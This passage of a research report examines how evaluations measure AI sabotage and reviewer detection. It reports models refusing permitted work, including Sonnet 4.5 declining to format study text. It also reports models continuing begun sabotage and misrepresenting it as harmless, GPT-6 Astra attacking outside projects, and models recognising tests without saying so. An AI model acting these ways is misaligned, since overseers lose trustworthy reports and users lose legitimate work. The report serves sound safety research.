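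The harmless changes in an evaluation are as important as the harmful ones. If they are tidier, shorter or more routine than the sabotaged changes, reviewers can score well by objecting to whatever looks unusual. Such a score would be a poor guide to how well they would catch sabotage by an agent that writes everything in the project's style. The Minnesota study was hard to interpret partly because it had no proper comparison group. Readers of an evaluation therefore need to know whether the harmless changes looked equally conventional, and how often reviewers rejected them.

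A reviewer's request for tidier code can remove a planted flaw, as it might have with the third Minnesota patch, even if the reviewer didn't notice the flaw. An evaluation that counts every rejection as a detection will therefore overstate reviewers' ability to detect sabotage. It will understate that ability if it counts every flagged unintentional bug as a false alarm. Such bugs could be common in an evaluation that uses real accepted changes as its harmless examples, since about 15% of the university's commits turned out to be faulty when they were re-reviewed.

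Reviewers at xz didn't see the altered build file, so they couldn't catch it. An evaluation that shows reviewers a list of changed lines tests only how well they review those lines. A high score doesn't show that they would catch sabotage in generated files, build settings or anything else an agent can alter without a pull request. Anthropic states that its human reviews cover most of the important code used in model development and infrastructure but only some of its research code, so a result from model development or infrastructure code may not apply to research code.

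The number of attempts also matters, as it did with the three hypocrite commits. Even if reviewers caught all of 20 independent attempts, the result would be compatible with a miss rate as high as 14% on similar ones. If the 20 attempts were variations on a single idea, they would provide even less information about other kinds of attack.

### Whether models would try

In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) looked for sabotage by models working as research assistants. They placed Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and an early version of Claude Opus 4.5 in simulated jobs inside an AI company. The models had to help monitor, change or improve an AI system, sometimes one that appeared to be themselves. Each job gave them chances to do the work badly on purpose.

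The researchers found no confirmed sabotage. An automated grader flagged a small share of the runs. People checked some of these by hand and found only false alarms, as the base-rate calculation would predict if sabotage was absent or very rare. Usually the model had given a reasonable justification for a poor choice. The researchers couldn't completely rule out sabotage in these cases, but they thought it more likely that the models had occasionally misunderstood the task.

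Two of the models often refused the work openly, particularly when it involved making AI systems less autonomous. Sonnet 4.5 even refused to help format some of the text for the study. Open refusals are inconvenient but far easier to deal with than work a model has secretly done badly.

UK AISI's follow-up, *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research*, also reports no spontaneous sabotage, this time from four newer Claude models in 297 scenarios. The institute then gave the models a history in which sabotage had already begun, as might happen if one agent took over another's work. Claude Mythos Preview actively continued the sabotage in 7% of cases, Sonnet 4.6 in 4% and Opus 4.6 in 3%, while Opus 4.7 never did. When Mythos Preview continued sabotage that the earlier reasoning had openly discussed, it presented its work as harmless in 65% of cases, compared with 5% to 8%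 for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.

These studies concerned research tasks, and the case study did not test code sabotage specifically. A model might also misbehave only when it was confident it wouldn't be caught, or in a situation the researchers hadn't thought of.

Tests prompted by real incidents gave less comforting results. In *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks*, Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues (2026) gave OpenAI's models difficult simulated security exercises with the usual safeguards off. GPT-6 Astra tried to deliver harmful code to an outside open-source project in 29% of runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 6%, close to the rates that Järviniemi and colleagues later found. In ten scenarios that had provoked the most misbehaviour, Astra took action against outsiders in 26 of 50 runs. After the researchers added a line saying that anything not listed as in scope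 was out of scope, it did so in 4 of 49.

As in the July incident, the models were attacking outsiders to finish a task, not secretly sabotaging their own user's work. The large effect of one added line suggests that Astra's behaviour depended heavily on how clearly the limits were stated. In OpenAI's own tests, Astra was less likely overall than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate security and safety restrictions, but a model can behave better on average and still behave worse in one kind of situation. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) adds that observing no failures doesn't establish that a model is reliable in other settings.

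Models often suspect they are being tested, which limits such results because a model may behave better in a test than in real work. In the four-model case study, Sonnet 4.5 mentioned that it might be in a test in 36% of cases when it reasoned before answering, and the early version of Opus 4.5 did so in 17%. The models could barely distinguish simulated coding jobs from real ones when the tasks were routine, but the sabotage scenarios were easier to recognise as simulated because the stakes were unusually high.

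Counting the times a model says it is being tested probably underestimates how often it recognises a test. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, cites UK AISI tests in which Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but disclosed any awareness of them in only 2.3% of interactions. The model may not have been thinking about being tested in the other interactions, but a model's silence is poor evidence that it believed the situation was real.

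A model's suspicion that it is in a test or simulation can distort results in either direction. Astra may have attacked more often because it thought its targets were simulated, while models that suspected their alignment was being tested generally held back. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend taking bad behaviour seriously even when a model has said its surroundings are simulated, partly because some models also say this in real use. Good behaviour by a suspicious model is harder to interpret, because the model may be less suspicious when fixing an ordinary bug.
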